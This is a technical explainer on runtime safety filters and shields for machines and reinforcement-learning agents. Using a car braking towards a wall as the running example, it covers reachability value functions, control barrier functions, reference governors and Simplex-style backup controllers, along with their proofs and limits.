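# Safety filters and shields: how runtime layers correct unsafe commands, and what each guarantees

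## What safety filters and shields do

A safety filter is a layer of software between a source of commands and the machine that carries them out. The source may be a person, a conventional program or a policy learned from data. At each control cycle, the filter takes the machine's current condition and the latest command, then either passes the command on or replaces it with one that keeps the machine within set limits. A shield does a similar job but comes from formal methods, the part of computer science concerned with proofs about programs and circuits, and it usually works on a finite model with a list of actions. Aerospace engineers call the whole family runtime assurance. Such layers run on fighter aircraft, cars, walking robots and spacecraft simulators, and part of their appeal is that engineers can check the layer without checking the source of the commands. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues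 (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the safety proof does not become harder when the controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when the controller changes.

### The car and the wall

A car driving towards a wall may already be going too fast to stop, even though it has not hit anything yet. Nearly all of the theory of safety filters follows from the difference between being safe now and being able to stay safe, and a very small model is enough to define that difference exactly.

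The state of a system is a set of numbers that is enough to predict its motion under given inputs. For the car, these are its position x1 and its speed x2. The wall is at x1 = 0 and the car approaches from the negative side, so a car at x1 = −2 is two units from the wall. The command is the acceleration that the driver or program specifies, and the input, u, is the acceleration that the car applies after any correction. Position changes at the rate x2 and speed changes at the rate u. This model is called the double integrator, and Hobbs and colleagues use the same equations for a spacecraft moving in a straight line towards an object.

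The car must stay at or before the wall, x1 ≤ 0, which is a state constraint. Its engine and brakes can deliver only accelerations between −1 and 1, which is an input constraint. The constraint set contains every state that currently satisfies every state constraint, so here it contains every position at or before the wall, at any speed. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from the wall and moving at 100 miles per hour is still in the constraint set.

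The stopping distance separates the hopeless states from the others. A car at speed x2 that brakes at the full rate of 1 needs x2 units of time to stop. Its speed falls evenly to zero, so it averages x2/2 on the way and covers a distance of x2²/2. The road left is −x1. The car can therefore stop in time exactly when x2²/2 ≤ −x1, and doubling both sides and collecting the terms gives

h = −2·x1 − x2² ≥ 0.

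This test applies while the car moves towards the wall. If the car is stopped or reversing, any position up to the wall is safe, and h is −x1.

For a car moving forward, when h is positive, h/2 is the gap that remains after an emergency stop. When h is negative, the car hits the wall at a speed of √(−h) despite full braking. Three cars at x1 = −2 are the same distance from the wall but have different speeds. The car at speed 1 has h = 3 and can stop with 1.5 units to spare. The car at speed 2 has h = 0 and stops just at the wall. The car at speed 3 has h = −5 and hits the wall at a speed of about 2.2.

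The safe set contains the states within the constraint set from which the car can avoid a violation forever. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) call it the maximal safe set in *The Safety Filter*, other control theorists call it the viability kernel, and researchers who work on shields call it the winning region. In the car model it is the set where h ≥ 0 (with x1 ≤ 0), as a short calculation shows. While the car moves forward, h changes at the rate −2·x2·(1 + u). Full braking (u = −1) makes that rate zero, so h stays constant until the car stops. Every state in the safe set therefore has an admissible input that keeps the car in the set, which makes the set control-invariant. Any other admissible input makes the rate negative, so no input can raise h while the car moves forward, and a car that has left the safe set cannot return to it before reaching the wall.

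Full braking is the backup controller here. A backup controller, also called a fallback policy, keeps the system safe when the command cannot be used. Other machines need different backups. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air but can fly a loiter circle, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that stays clear of its target.

The choice of backup affects how much the filter restricts the system. Suppose the engineers trust only half-strength braking, perhaps for passenger comfort. The stopping distance doubles to x2², and the condition becomes −x1 − x2² ≥ 0. At x1 = −2, the highest permitted speed drops from 2 to about 1.4. The smaller set is still control-invariant, so a filter built on it is still sound, but it will interfere with harmless commands. The set of collision-free positions at rest is also control-invariant, but a filter built on it would never let the robot move, and Hsu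 and colleagues remark that some customers may return such a robot because it does nothing. The hard part is finding a large control-invariant set, since finding some such set is usually easy.

### From a command to an input

A safety filter maps a state and a command to an input. Hobbs and colleagues give it two aims, in order of priority. It must enforce the state constraints, and it should keep the input as close to the command as the first aim allows, usually measured by the size of the difference between them. The filter needs no information about where the command came from. If it always returns a safe input, the whole system is guaranteed to stay safe for all time, whichever controller issues the commands. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) also describes safety filters as independent of the control policy.

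Hsu and colleagues also define an ideal filter, which they call perfect or least restrictive. It passes every command that keeps the next state inside the largest safe set and changes only those that would take the system out of it. If the car starts at rest 1.75 units from the wall and the command stays at full acceleration, as in the simulations by Hobbs and colleagues, h starts at 3.5 and falls as the car gains speed. In continuous time, h reaches zero at the halfway point, 0.875 units from the wall, when the car's speed is about 1.32. The ideal filter changes nothing until then. At h = 0, only full braking (u = −1) keeps h from falling further, so the filter applies it and the car comes to rest at the wall.

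With a filter of this kind, the task controller doesn't need to account for safety. Hsu and colleagues show that if the machine and its filter are treated as a single modified machine, a controller designed only for performance can do as well as any safe controller. They add that nobody can compute the ideal filter for most practical robots. Working filters therefore block some commands that the ideal filter would allow, so that the computation finishes in time.

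Clamping, or saturation, limits a command to what the engine and brakes can deliver. For the car, a hard clamp computes max(−1, min(1, u)), which turns a command of 3 into 1 and leaves a command of 0.4 unchanged. The result always satisfies the input constraint, but the clamp does not enforce the state constraint, because the formula does not depend on the car's position or speed. If the car is at x1 = −2 with speed 2, on the edge of the safe set, and the command is an acceleration of 1, the clamp leaves the command unchanged. After 0.1 time units, the car is at −1.795 with speed 2.1, and h has dropped to −0.82. The car is still almost 1.8 units from the wall, but it will hit the wall at a speed of about 0.9 even if it brakes fully from then on. A rule that blocks a command only when the next position is beyond the wall would also have allowed this command.

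The input constraint still matters because it determines which states are in the safe set. With unlimited brakes, every state short of the wall would be safe. If the designer assumed stronger brakes than the car has, the filter will intervene too late, and clamping its output afterwards will not correct the error.

Wind, worn motors and modelling errors also make real machines behave differently from their models. Theorists treat these as disturbances and handle them in two main ways. A robust guarantee holds for every disturbance within a stated bound. If a slope can add or remove up to 0.2 of acceleration, the car's guaranteed net braking rate is only 0.8, the stopping distance grows to x2²/1.6, and the highest safe speed at x1 = −2 falls from 2 to about 1.79. A probabilistic guarantee holds with at least a stated probability, given a distribution for the disturbances. Hsu and colleagues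 consider the probabilistic kind suitable where uncertainty is high and the stakes are limited, as with a robot vacuum cleaner. They are warier of it for road vehicles, because it allows for a catastrophic failure even when every modelling assumption holds. They also reject the complaint that guarantees promise "absolute safety", arguing that a guarantee rules out only one specified class of failure, and only under stated operating conditions.

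Hobbs and colleagues list several drawbacks of filters: added complexity, more components that can fail, more evidence to gather for certification and a larger surface for cyberattack. They advise against adding a filter if a simple controller meets the requirements or if engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively.

### Shields and reinforcement learning

A shield is a runtime layer that an algorithm computes from a model of the environment and a formal specification of what must never happen. It either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from (a pre-shield) or replaces any unsafe action the agent chooses (a post-shield).

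The word "agent" comes from reinforcement learning, the field that accounts for most recent use of shields. There, a program learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. A policy is the rule that assigns actions to states, and the goal of training is a policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each transition and, for every state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. That distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

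An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose consequences it has not yet learned, and a penalty for crashing helps only after it has crashed. Even a fully trained agent is not guaranteed to be safe, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review article in *Communications of the ACM*, explains. These problems have led to interest in a safety layer that works both during and after training.

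For the car, a designer can divide the road and the range of speeds into cells and allow three actions: brake, coast and accelerate. The shield is then in effect a table that lists, for each cell, the actions after which the car can still avoid the wall whatever the environment does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar example, in which a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before any sensor could detect a fall. Both traditions therefore rely on a set of states that the system can stay inside for ever. They start from different descriptions. A specification in logic can refer directly to sequences of events, for instance that a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds. In control theory, the designer would have to add a timer to the state before a state constraint could express the same rule.

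### Where the methods came from

Several research communities developed these layers separately, and Hobbs and colleagues list nine names for the approach, among them sandboxing, active safety and emergency braking. The earliest source is a theorem from the 1940s in which the mathematician Nagumo gave exact conditions for a system never to leave a set. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea from there through several independent rediscoveries to the control barrier function, a function like h that restricts the input through a limit on how fast the function may decrease. Reachability analysis, which finds the safe set by working backwards from the failures, owes much to Rufus Isaacs, who studied games of pursuit and evasion at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s. In the mid-1990s engineers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute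 described Simplex, a design that switches from a complex controller to a simple trusted one when a monitor detects danger. Shields came last, when Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues proposed them in *Shield Synthesis* (2015) for reactive systems, which must answer each input without delay, such as the controller of a traffic light. They were concerned with hardware that is too complex to verify or that comes from a supplier who does not disclose the design. Two years later Alshiekh and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, put a shield around a learning agent.

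### Reference governors

A neighbouring method corrects the machine's behaviour at a different point. Many controllers receive a target, called the reference, and work out the inputs that bring the machine to it. A reference governor changes the target and leaves the controller and its output alone. (Papers on governors often use "command" for the target itself, and the closely related command governor takes its name from that usage.)

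A parking controller might set the acceleration equal to the distance from the target minus the current speed. If the car starts at rest at x1 = −1 and the target is at the wall, the car overshoots by about 16 per cent of the distance and hits the wall. A governor predicts the overshoot and gives the controller a target of about −0.14 instead. The car then just reaches the wall, and the governor can move the target the rest of the way once it predicts that the car won't go past the wall.

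*Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (Oveissi and Goel, 2026) describes the governor's classical calculation. Let r be the desired target and g the target that the governor applied at the previous step. The governor considers new targets g + κ·(r − g), with κ between 0 and 1. For each candidate, it predicts how the machine and its controller would respond if the target stayed fixed, and it picks the largest κ for which the prediction violates no state or input constraint. If r itself is admissible, κ is 1 and the governor applies r unchanged. At worst, κ is 0 and the governor keeps the old target. The argument for safety is that the old target was admissible at the previous step, so keeping it continues a motion that the governor has already checked.

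That argument requires a fixed and adequate model of the machine together with its controller. Oveissi and Goel study a controller that relearns its model during operation, so a target that is admissible at one step can become inadmissible at the next. Their governor searches over all targets in a range. When none is admissible, it chooses the one with the smallest predicted violation, with a slight preference for targets near the desired one. They test it in simulation and state that they do not prove constraint satisfaction or stability.

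This difference in position matters when nobody has verified the controller. A governor acts before the controller, so its predictions can be only as accurate as its model of the controller. If the controller is a human driver or a large neural network, such a model may not exist. A safety filter acts on the controller's output and needs only a model of the machine. For this reason, Hobbs and colleagues treat governors as a related safety method and exclude them from their definition of runtime assurance.

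### Proofs, experiments and service records

A proof about a filter covers every possible command, including those no tester would think of. For the car, the calculation with h shows that no sequence of requests can push it into the wall as long as the filter works as described. But the proof applies to a model of the car, which assumes that the brakes deliver −1, the sensors report the true position and speed, and the filter finishes its computation in time. Hobbs and colleagues note that guarantees derived from the model are invalid if the real machine deviates significantly from it.

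Experiments can test those assumptions. They can also measure what a proof usually doesn't cover, such as how often the filter intervenes, how much it reduces performance and how a learning agent behaves when a layer keeps altering its actions. Experiments are poor at showing that a failure is very rare. If the failure rate is constant, an engineer who sees no failures in n hours can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3/n per hour. Commercial aviation uses a threshold of one per billion flight hours for the failures it calls "extremely improbable". Showing by testing alone that a system meets that threshold would take about three billion hours without a failure.

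Service records show how a layer performs in real weather, with ageing parts and working operators. The best-known case is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which has flown on F-16 fighters since 2014 and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Such a record can show that a layer has saved aircraft, how often it intervened unnecessarily, and whether pilots left it switched on. Its main weakness is that the commands come from trained pilots, who rarely try to fly into the ground. Years of good service with them are weak evidence of how the layer would handle a program that pushes against the limits on every flight.

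## Proofs for filters that compute the safe set in advance

A few lines of algebra gave a formula for the car's safe set. Most machines have no such formula, so engineers either compute the set numerically before the machine runs, using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, or look for a function that describes a smaller safe set, called a control barrier function. In both cases the filter does little computation at runtime, and its proof depends on the set or function prepared beforehand.

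### Safety as a game

Reachability analysis treats safety as a game between the controller and a disturbance, which can also represent another driver. The controller chooses inputs to avoid failure, and the analysis assumes that the disturbance acts to cause it, within stated bounds. A controller that avoids failure under the worst disturbance also avoids it under any other disturbance within those bounds, so its guarantee is robust.

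A yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the car hits the wall, is awkward to optimise. Hsu and colleagues recount that Isaacs showed the players can compete over a number instead. For the car, that number is its smallest distance to the wall at any time. The controller tries to maximise it and the disturbance tries to minimise it. The car crashes exactly when the result is negative.

Let m(x) be the margin at state x, which is negative inside the failure region and non-negative outside it. For the car, m(x) = −x1. Let F(x, u, d) be the state one step later under input u and disturbance d. The value V_k(x) is the smallest margin between step k and a final step H when both players choose as well as they can. It follows from a recursion that starts at the end and works backwards:

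V_H(x) = m(x)

V_k(x) = min{ m(x), max over u of min over d of V_{k+1}(F(x, u, d)) }

The outer minimum is the smaller of the current margin and the best margin the controller can guarantee from the next step on. Because the minimum over d is inside the maximum over u, the disturbance can depend on the controller's current input but not on later ones. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation with the same running example of a braking car, calls this order the conservative choice, since a guarantee that holds when the disturbance can depend on the current input also holds when it can't.

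Take time steps of length 1 and no disturbance, and put the car at x1 = −2 with speed 2. With no steps left, its value is the present margin, 2. With one step left, the best input is full braking, which brings the car to x1 = −0.5, so the value falls to 0.5. With two steps left, the car stops just at the wall and the value is 0. Further steps change nothing. At speed 3 the values run 2, −0.5, −2 and −2.5, and then stay at −2.5. (The model has no physical wall, so a negative value measures how far the car overshoots.)

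These numbers match the formula V = −x1 − x2²/2 when the car is moving forward, which is half of the h defined earlier, and V = −x1 otherwise. The slope from the earlier example lowers the value at x1 = −2 and speed 2 from 0 to −0.5, which makes that state unsafe.

Hsu and colleagues warn that a calculation in steps can miss a violation between them. Suppose the car is at the wall with speed 0.5 and brakes fully for one time unit. At the end of the step it is back at the wall and reversing, so the recursion finds no failure, but halfway through it was 0.125 units past the wall. The continuous-time version closes this gap. It replaces the recursion with a partial differential equation, or more exactly a variational inequality:

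min{ m(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇V·f(x, u, d) } = 0

Here f gives the rate of change of the state, and ∇V is the gradient of V, its slope in each state variable. A solver typically lays a grid over the state space, sets V = m at every grid point and moves backwards in time. At each step it updates V with the second term, then caps the result at m(x).

### What the sign of the value function proves

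As the horizon grows, the values usually converge to a limit, V(x). The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest safe set, and the proof follows from the recursion.

V is the smaller of two numbers, so if V(x) ≥ 0, both are non-negative. The first being non-negative means that x violates no constraint now. Because the second is also non-negative, some input keeps V non-negative at the next state whatever the disturbance does. The same argument applies at every later state, so a controller can keep the system safe forever. If V(x) < 0, the value is already negative for some finite horizon, so the disturbance can force a failure within that many steps whatever the controller does, and no safe set can contain x.

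The least restrictive filter can be built directly from V. At each cycle, the filter computes the worst value that the command could lead to, min over d of V(F(x, u, d)). If the result is non-negative, the filter passes the command. Otherwise, it applies the input whose worst-case next value is highest. If the machine starts in the safe set, every input that the filter returns keeps it there, for any sequence of commands.

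A practical drawback is that the filter can jolt passengers by switching abruptly between full braking and full acceleration, which the proof does not rule out. Suppose the car starts at x1 = −0.55 with speed 1, so that h = 0.1, the filter acts every 0.1 time units, and the command is always full acceleration. The filter brakes fully for eight cycles, until the speed is 0.2. At that speed, one cycle of full acceleration reduces h from 0.1 to exactly 0, so the filter allows it. It then brakes fully again until the car stops at the wall.

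Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, saw the same behaviour in a simulated rocket that had to reach a landing pad within one second. (Reaching a target uses the same mathematics with the signs reversed.) The switching filter produced spikes of maximum thrust. It also left the rocket slightly outside the pad, because the simulation's time step delayed the switch and a filter that waits until the last moment leaves no time for such a delay. Control was smoother with a filter that starts to correct earlier and limits how fast V may approach zero, an idea taken from control barrier functions.

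### The limit on dimension

A grid solver stores a value for every combination of the state variables. With 101 points per variable, two variables need 10,201 values, four need more than 10^8 and six need more than 10^12. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), one copy of V for six variables takes several terabytes. A robot arm has at least two variables per joint, an angle and a speed, so an arm with six joints has at least twelve.

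In 2023, Hsu and colleagues put the limit for computing a safe set on a grid at six continuous variables. In 2026, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations* still gave the range as "roughly five or six", with computing times of seconds to minutes. Even six is often too many, and Borquez and colleagues, for example, judged a grid unsuitable for their six-variable rocket model.

Computing V has become much faster for problems below that limit. This matters because V is valid only for the obstacles and disturbance bounds used to compute it, so a robot that discovers a new obstacle needs a new V. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, November 2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that handles a standard three-variable pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds. A four-variable problem takes 16 milliseconds with 31 points per variable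 and 220 milliseconds with 51. A control loop that runs 30 times a second allows about 33 milliseconds per cycle, which is enough for all but the 220-millisecond computation.

Weekly and Bayen state that the work still grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 31 points per variable, each new variable multiplies the work by at least 31, so a fifth would increase the computation time from 16 milliseconds to about half a second, and a sixth would increase it to about 15 seconds. They also advise treating a thin band along the edge of the computed set as uncertain, because rounding can flip the classification there. They measured the solver's speed and accuracy but left testing the recomputed set inside a working safety filter to future work.

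Engineers can sometimes split a large system into smaller ones or start the solver from a good first guess. Neural networks can approximate V for far larger systems, with up to 80 variables in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026), but the proof doesn't apply to an approximate V.

### Control barrier functions

Designers who use a control barrier function need only one safe set, which need not be the largest, and a function h that is non-negative exactly on that set. Ames and colleagues present control barrier functions as the counterpart of Lyapunov functions, the standard tool for proving that a system settles at a target.

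The usual theory covers machines whose state changes at the rate a(x) + b(x)·u, where a describes the motion without any input and b describes how the input acts on it. Engineers call such a system control-affine. The car is one, since its speed changes at the rate u. Let h be a function with continuous slopes whose non-negative states all satisfy the state constraints. It is a control barrier function if, at every state with h(x) ≥ 0, some admissible input satisfies

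ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes. The function α must be continuous and strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0.

The function α sets how fast the machine may use up its safety margin. At the edge of the set, h is zero, so it must not fall. Further inside, h may fall, and the larger it is, the faster it may fall. If the rule were ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere, the machine could never use any of its margin. With the common choice α(h) = γ·h, where γ is a positive constant, h can fall no faster than an exponential decay at rate γ. For γ = 1 and a starting value of 1, h is at least 0.37 after one time unit and at least 0.05 after three.

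At each cycle the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − command‖² over admissible u, subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Because the system is control-affine, the condition is linear in u. If the input limits are linear too, the filter's optimization problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve at a high rate. With one condition and no input limits, the problem has a closed-form solution, which *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) uses. If the command meets the condition, the filter returns it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter shifts it just far enough to meet the condition with equality, in the direction in which the input raises h fastest.

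### What "minimal" intervention means

Put the car at x1 = −1 with speed 1 and let the command be +1. Here h = 2 − 1 = 1, and the condition is

−2·x2·(1 + u) + α(h) ≥ 0.

With α(h) = h, this becomes −2(1 + u) + 1 ≥ 0, so the input can be at most −0.5. The filter therefore changes the command from full acceleration to half braking, and it would also replace a command to coast with half braking. With α(h) = 4h, the condition becomes −2(1 + u) + 4 ≥ 0, so the input can be as high as 1 and the full-acceleration command passes unchanged.

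Both filters protect the same safe set, and the same theorem covers both. The quadratic program is "minimally invasive" only in the sense that it finds the nearest input among those that satisfy the designer's condition, which depends on the choice of α. At speed 1, a filter with α(h) = h starts to alter a command of +1 when the car is 2.5 units from the wall. With α(h) = 4h it starts at 1 unit, and the least restrictive filter starts at 0.5 units. When there are several inputs, someone also has to decide how much a change in steering counts against a change in braking, because that determines which input is nearest.

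A very large γ makes the filter behave almost like the least restrictive one, which corrects late and abruptly. The length of the control cycle also limits how large γ can be. For a filter that acts every Δt time units, Hsu and colleagues require α(h) to be less than h/Δt, since otherwise h could fall below zero before the next correction. With a cycle of 0.1 time units, γ must stay below 10.

Giving the command more freedom does not always improve the result either. When Borquez and colleagues raised γ in the rocket problem, the total cost of the flight fell until γ reached about 1 and then rose slightly. With a larger γ, the filter intervened later and then had to make corrections near the edge that added more to the total cost.

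### Why the machine stays in the set

For α(h) = γ·h and a machine that starts inside the set, with h(0) > 0, the proof takes four steps.

1. Suppose the machine does reach the edge, and let T be the first time at which h = 0.
2. Until T the machine is inside the set, so the filter enforces ḣ ≥ −γ·h.
3. The product e^(γt)·h(t) changes at the rate e^(γt)·(ḣ + γ·h), which is never negative, so the product never falls.
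4. At time T, h is therefore at least e^(−γT)·h(0), which is positive. This contradicts the first step, so the machine never reaches the edge.

Other choices of α, and machines that start exactly on the edge, need a more careful argument, because a machine can still drift out of the set when ḣ = 0 at the edge. For example, suppose a point moves along a line with constant velocity 1, and let h = −x³, which is non-negative for x ≤ 0. The condition holds everywhere inside the set with α(h) = 3·h^(2/3), and at x = 0 the rate of change of h is −3x² = 0, as the rule requires. The point still moves out of the set, because the slope of h is zero at the edge.

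*Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints* (Cohen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives the general proof, which builds on Nagumo's theorem. The proof assumes that h is not flat anywhere on the edge of the safe set, so every edge point has a direction in which h rises. It adds a tiny push in that direction to the machine's motion. With the push, h strictly increases whenever the machine touches the edge, so the machine cannot leave the set. As the push shrinks to zero, the altered paths approach the real one, which also stays inside because the set includes its edge.

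That last step needs the filtered motion to be Lipschitz continuous, which means that the rate of motion changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in state. An optimiser does not automatically produce a control law that ensures this. In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) found conditions under which it does for an optimisation program that combines a barrier function with a Lyapunov function.

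### What the proof assumes

If the dynamics are not affine in the input, the barrier condition is still well defined, but the filter's optimization problem is no longer a quadratic program and may be slow or hard to solve. The other assumptions affect safety directly.

The function must be valid for the machine's real input limits. Suppose a designer believes the car can brake at a rate of 2 and therefore uses h = −4·x1 − x2². At x1 = −1 and speed 2, h is zero and the condition requires an input of −2 or less. The car can deliver only −1, so the program has no solution and the filter returns nothing. A common remedy is a slack variable, which lets the program violate the condition at a high penalty. The program then always has a solution, but the guarantee holds only while the slack is zero, and the car in this example would still hit the wall.

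The input must also appear in the first derivative of h. The distance to the wall, h = −x1, does not meet this requirement. Its derivative is −x2, which does not contain the acceleration u, so the choice of input at a given moment cannot affect whether the condition holds. Higher-order barrier functions deal with this by applying the rule twice. The designer treats γ·h + ḣ, here −γ·x1 − x2, as a second barrier function, whose derivative does contain u. Input limits can make this construction fail too. With γ = 1, a car at x1 = −2 with speed 2 is on the edge of the second function's set, and staying in that set would again require braking at a rate of 2.

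### The value function as a barrier function

The function h = −2·x1 − x2² avoids all of these problems because it comes from reachability. It equals 2V while the car moves forward. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) show in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* that the long-run V works as a barrier function in general for systems without disturbance. Wherever V has a gradient, some admissible input keeps it from falling. Inside the safe set, −α(V) is never positive, so that input satisfies the barrier condition for every α. The quadratic program therefore always has a solution, and the filter protects the largest safe set instead of a smaller, hand-designed one. Borquez and colleagues add that an engineer can change γ while the machine runs, without recomputing V.

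*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations* describes two caveats. First, V can have kinks, where it has no gradient. For a robot driving straight at a pillar, V has a kink where swerving left and swerving right are equally good. This is the more serious caveat, because the filter uses the gradient at every cycle. Second, the argument establishes the condition only inside the safe set, although some definitions require it everywhere. This does not affect a machine that starts inside the set.

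Choi and colleagues built the permitted rate of decrease into the game. Their control barrier-value function B is the value of a game whose payoff is the smallest value of e^(γs)·m over time, where s is the time from now. The weight e^(γs) grows with time, so a small positive margin in the future lowers B less than the same margin now. The weight is always positive, so B has the same sign as V and describes the same safe set. With γ = 0 the two functions are equal.

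In the car example, at x1 = −1 and speed 1, V is 0.5 because an emergency stop would leave half a unit of distance. With γ = 1, the weighted margin during that stop never drops below its starting value, so B equals the current distance, 1. The condition Ḃ ≥ −B then holds for every admissible input, so this filter allows the command of +1, whereas the filter with α(h) = h cut it to −0.5. Choi and colleagues prove that B is the only solution (in the generalised sense that allows kinks) of a variational inequality like the one for V, with an extra term γB. For systems that are affine in both input and disturbance, a quadratic program then gives a control that is robust to bounded disturbances. A solver still has to compute B on a grid, so the same limit on dimension applies.

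### Are valid barrier functions too hard to find?

Critics of barrier functions point out that the theory assumes a valid h but gives no method for finding one. Hsu and colleagues agree that finding one is often difficult and call developing practical methods an open challenge. Choi and colleagues observe that most barrier functions in use are designed by hand for specific applications, and that input limits can make the quadratic program infeasible at any time.

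One reply is that a valid function can still be a poor one. The engineers from the earlier example who trusted only half-strength braking can use h = −x1 − x2², but no choice of α recovers the states that their smaller set leaves out. At x1 = −1 and speed 1, this h is zero, so the input may be at most −0.5 for every α. With the full-braking function, the same limit came from a cautious α, which the designer could relax.

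For small systems, reachability analysis gives the best possible function. For larger ones, researchers derive functions by hand, search for polynomial ones by optimisation or learn them from demonstrations. Hsu and colleagues find that these methods tend to work only for restricted classes of system and scale worse as they become more general. The objection is therefore strongest for machines with many variables, strongly nonlinear motion and tight input limits. The invariance proof is still correct for those machines, but researchers may have no function to apply it to.

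### Filtered systems that stall

The other objection is that even if the function is valid and the machine is safe, the machine may never finish its task. Imagine a robot on a flat floor whose velocity equals its input. Its goal is at the origin, and a round pillar of radius 1 is centred 3 units to the right of the goal. The controller always commands a velocity straight towards the goal. If the robot arrives at the far side of the pillar, 4 units to the right of the goal, the command points directly into the pillar. The nearest input that satisfies the barrier condition is zero, so the robot stops there for good. Control theorists call such a point an undesired equilibrium.

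With this controller, a robot slightly off the line through the goal and the pillar does not stall, because part of the command points sideways and carries it around the pillar. But if the controller corrects sideways errors more than four times as strongly as it closes the distance to the goal, the sideways part of the filtered input points back towards the line. The robot then returns to the stalling point from a whole region of starting positions. Without the pillar, the unfiltered controller would have brought the robot to the goal from anywhere. Chen and colleagues cite earlier results in which filters also caused endless loops and paths that run off to infinity.

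Their remedy is to train the controller and the filter together. They keep h fixed and the filter active throughout, and adjust the controller's gains, the slope of α and the weights that define "nearest" in the quadratic program. They simulate the filtered system from 512 random starting points, score each run by its distance from the goal during the run and at the end, and change the parameters to improve the average score. A separate constraint ensures that the controller would still reach the goal without the filter. They prove that if the first controller satisfies this constraint, every later one does too, so an engineer can stop the training at any point.

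They tested the method on three planar problems. In the first, the system had to stay inside a disk. The initial controller produced two undesired equilibria on the edge, one of which attracted nearby paths. After training, there were no undesired equilibria. The second problem had a single round obstacle. The initial controller had one attracting equilibrium, but after training every simulated path reached the goal. The third had five elliptical obstacles inside a box. Before training, three equilibria attracted paths and a fourth did not. After training, some equilibria remained, but none attracted paths, and all the sampled runs reached the goal.

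No such training can remove every stalling point. Some paths pass a single obstacle on the left and others on the right, and a path that starts on the boundary between these two groups passes on neither side. For linear controllers, Chen and colleagues regard one unstable equilibrium as the best possible outcome. A real robot is unlikely to stay at such a point, because even the slightest disturbance moves it away.

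The evidence covers only part of the problem. The method applies to linear systems with linear controllers, and the tests used the simplest possible dynamics without input limits. Sampled runs improved, but there is no proof that every starting state succeeds. The remedy also changes the controller, which gives up part of what made filters attractive. Engineers can tune only α and the weights if the commands come from a person or from a program they cannot modify.

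## Proofs for filters that check a recovery plan at each step

A filter can prove that the current state is safe by finding one recovery plan that works from it, without mapping every safe state. For example, a car at x1 = −0.78 with speed 1.2 can brake fully and stop in 0.72 units, short of the wall, so its state is safe. The filters in this section look for such a plan at every control cycle. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, describe the general idea as extending a small, conservative safe set during operation, through backup plans that end inside it. The designer then only needs to find the small set in advance, but the filter must compute more while the machine runs.

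### Simplex: a switch to a backup controller

Simplex, the design from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, adds three parts to the controller that issues the commands. A backup controller computes a safe input at every cycle, a monitor watches for an approaching violation, and the decision logic sends either the command or the backup input to the machine. It never blends the two. Hobbs and colleagues give a basic version. Let F(x, u) be the state one cycle after x under input u, and let S be a set within the constraint set that the machine never leaves under the backup controller. At each cycle the filter does the following:

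1. Compute the trial state F(x, command).
2. If the trial state is in S, apply the command.
3. Otherwise, apply the backup input for the present state x.

The proof is an induction over cycles. Suppose the machine is in S now. If the filter passes the command, the next state is the trial state, which the filter has just verified is in S. If the filter applies the backup input, the next state is in S because the backup controller keeps the machine in S. So a machine that starts in S stays there, whatever the commands are.

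This argument depends on the trial step, because a monitor that tested only the present state could pass a command that takes the machine out of S within one cycle. Designers sometimes add a buffer by testing against a slightly smaller set. Hobbs and colleagues advise choosing a backup controller that also returns the machine to this smaller set if something pushes it out.

S only has to be safe under one particular controller, so it is easier to find than the largest safe set. For the car with full braking, the two sets are the same. For a machine with many variables, even S can be hard to write down, and the filter can instead test each state by simulation.

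### Simulating the backup after the proposed step

Researchers in reinforcement learning know this design as model predictive shielding, and Hobbs and colleagues describe a close relative as a simulation-based Simplex filter. The designer supplies a backup controller and a small backup set B, which satisfies every constraint and which the machine never leaves under the backup controller. For the car, B can contain every state at or before the wall in which the car is stopped or reversing. The filter then works as follows:

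1. Compute the trial state F(x, command).
2. Simulate the backup controller from the trial state for N steps.
3. If every simulated state satisfies the constraints and the last one is in B, apply the command.
4. Otherwise, apply the backup input for the present state x.

Suppose the present state passes the test in step 3, so that a simulated run from it is admissible and ends in B. If the filter lets the command through, the next state has just passed the same test. If the filter applies the backup input, the machine moves to the second state of a run already found to be admissible. The remaining N − 1 steps of that run end in B, and one more step under the backup controller stays in B. The next state therefore passes the test in either case, which completes the inductive step.

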